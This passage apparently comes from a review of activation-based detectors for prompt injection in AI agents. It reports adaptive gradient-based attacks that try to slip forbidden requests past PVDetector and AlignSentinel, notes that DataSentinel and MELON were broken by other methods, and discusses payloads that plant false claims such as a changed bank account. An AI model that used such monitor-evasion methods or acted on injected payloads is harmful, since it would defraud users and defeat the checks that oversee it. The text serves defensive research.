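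The PVDetector and AlignSentinel papers both report attacks aimed at their own detector. Wang and colleagues optimised text for 50 forbidden requests to get past the agent's rules and lower PVDetector's score. PVDetector still caught every attack, and as the attacker put more weight on lowering the score, the share that worked on the agent fell below 5%. A similar attack made AlignSentinel miss slightly more often, but far fewer of the attacks worked on the model. This suggests that it is hard to remove the features that reveal a payload without also removing those that make it effective. But both tests used the same gradient-based method, and AlignSentinel's ran for only 50 steps per example. DataSentinel and MELON also looked strong until Nasr and colleagues attacked them with other methods.

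Reading the agent's activations is least useful when the model doesn't detect any conflict. If an agent accepts a false statement that the company has changed its bank account, its activations may look much as they would for a true one. Checking the statement against the company's records would then help, even though more access to the activations wouldn't.

It therefore seems more important to isolate the detector's verdict from the agent than to isolate its reading of the text. A detector can share the agent's reading if the agent can't write or change the verdict, but that detector should not be the only check, because both still depend on the same model. A developer could also run a second copy of the model on just the user's request and the new tool output, and measure that copy's activations or attention. This would keep the payload out of the agent's context until the scan finished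 and would exclude false claims from earlier outputs. However, it would require an extra pass through a large model for every tool output, and the scan would miss the earlier turns and the other half of a split payload. The developer also needs access to the model's internals, which companies don't normally provide if they sell the model only through an online service.
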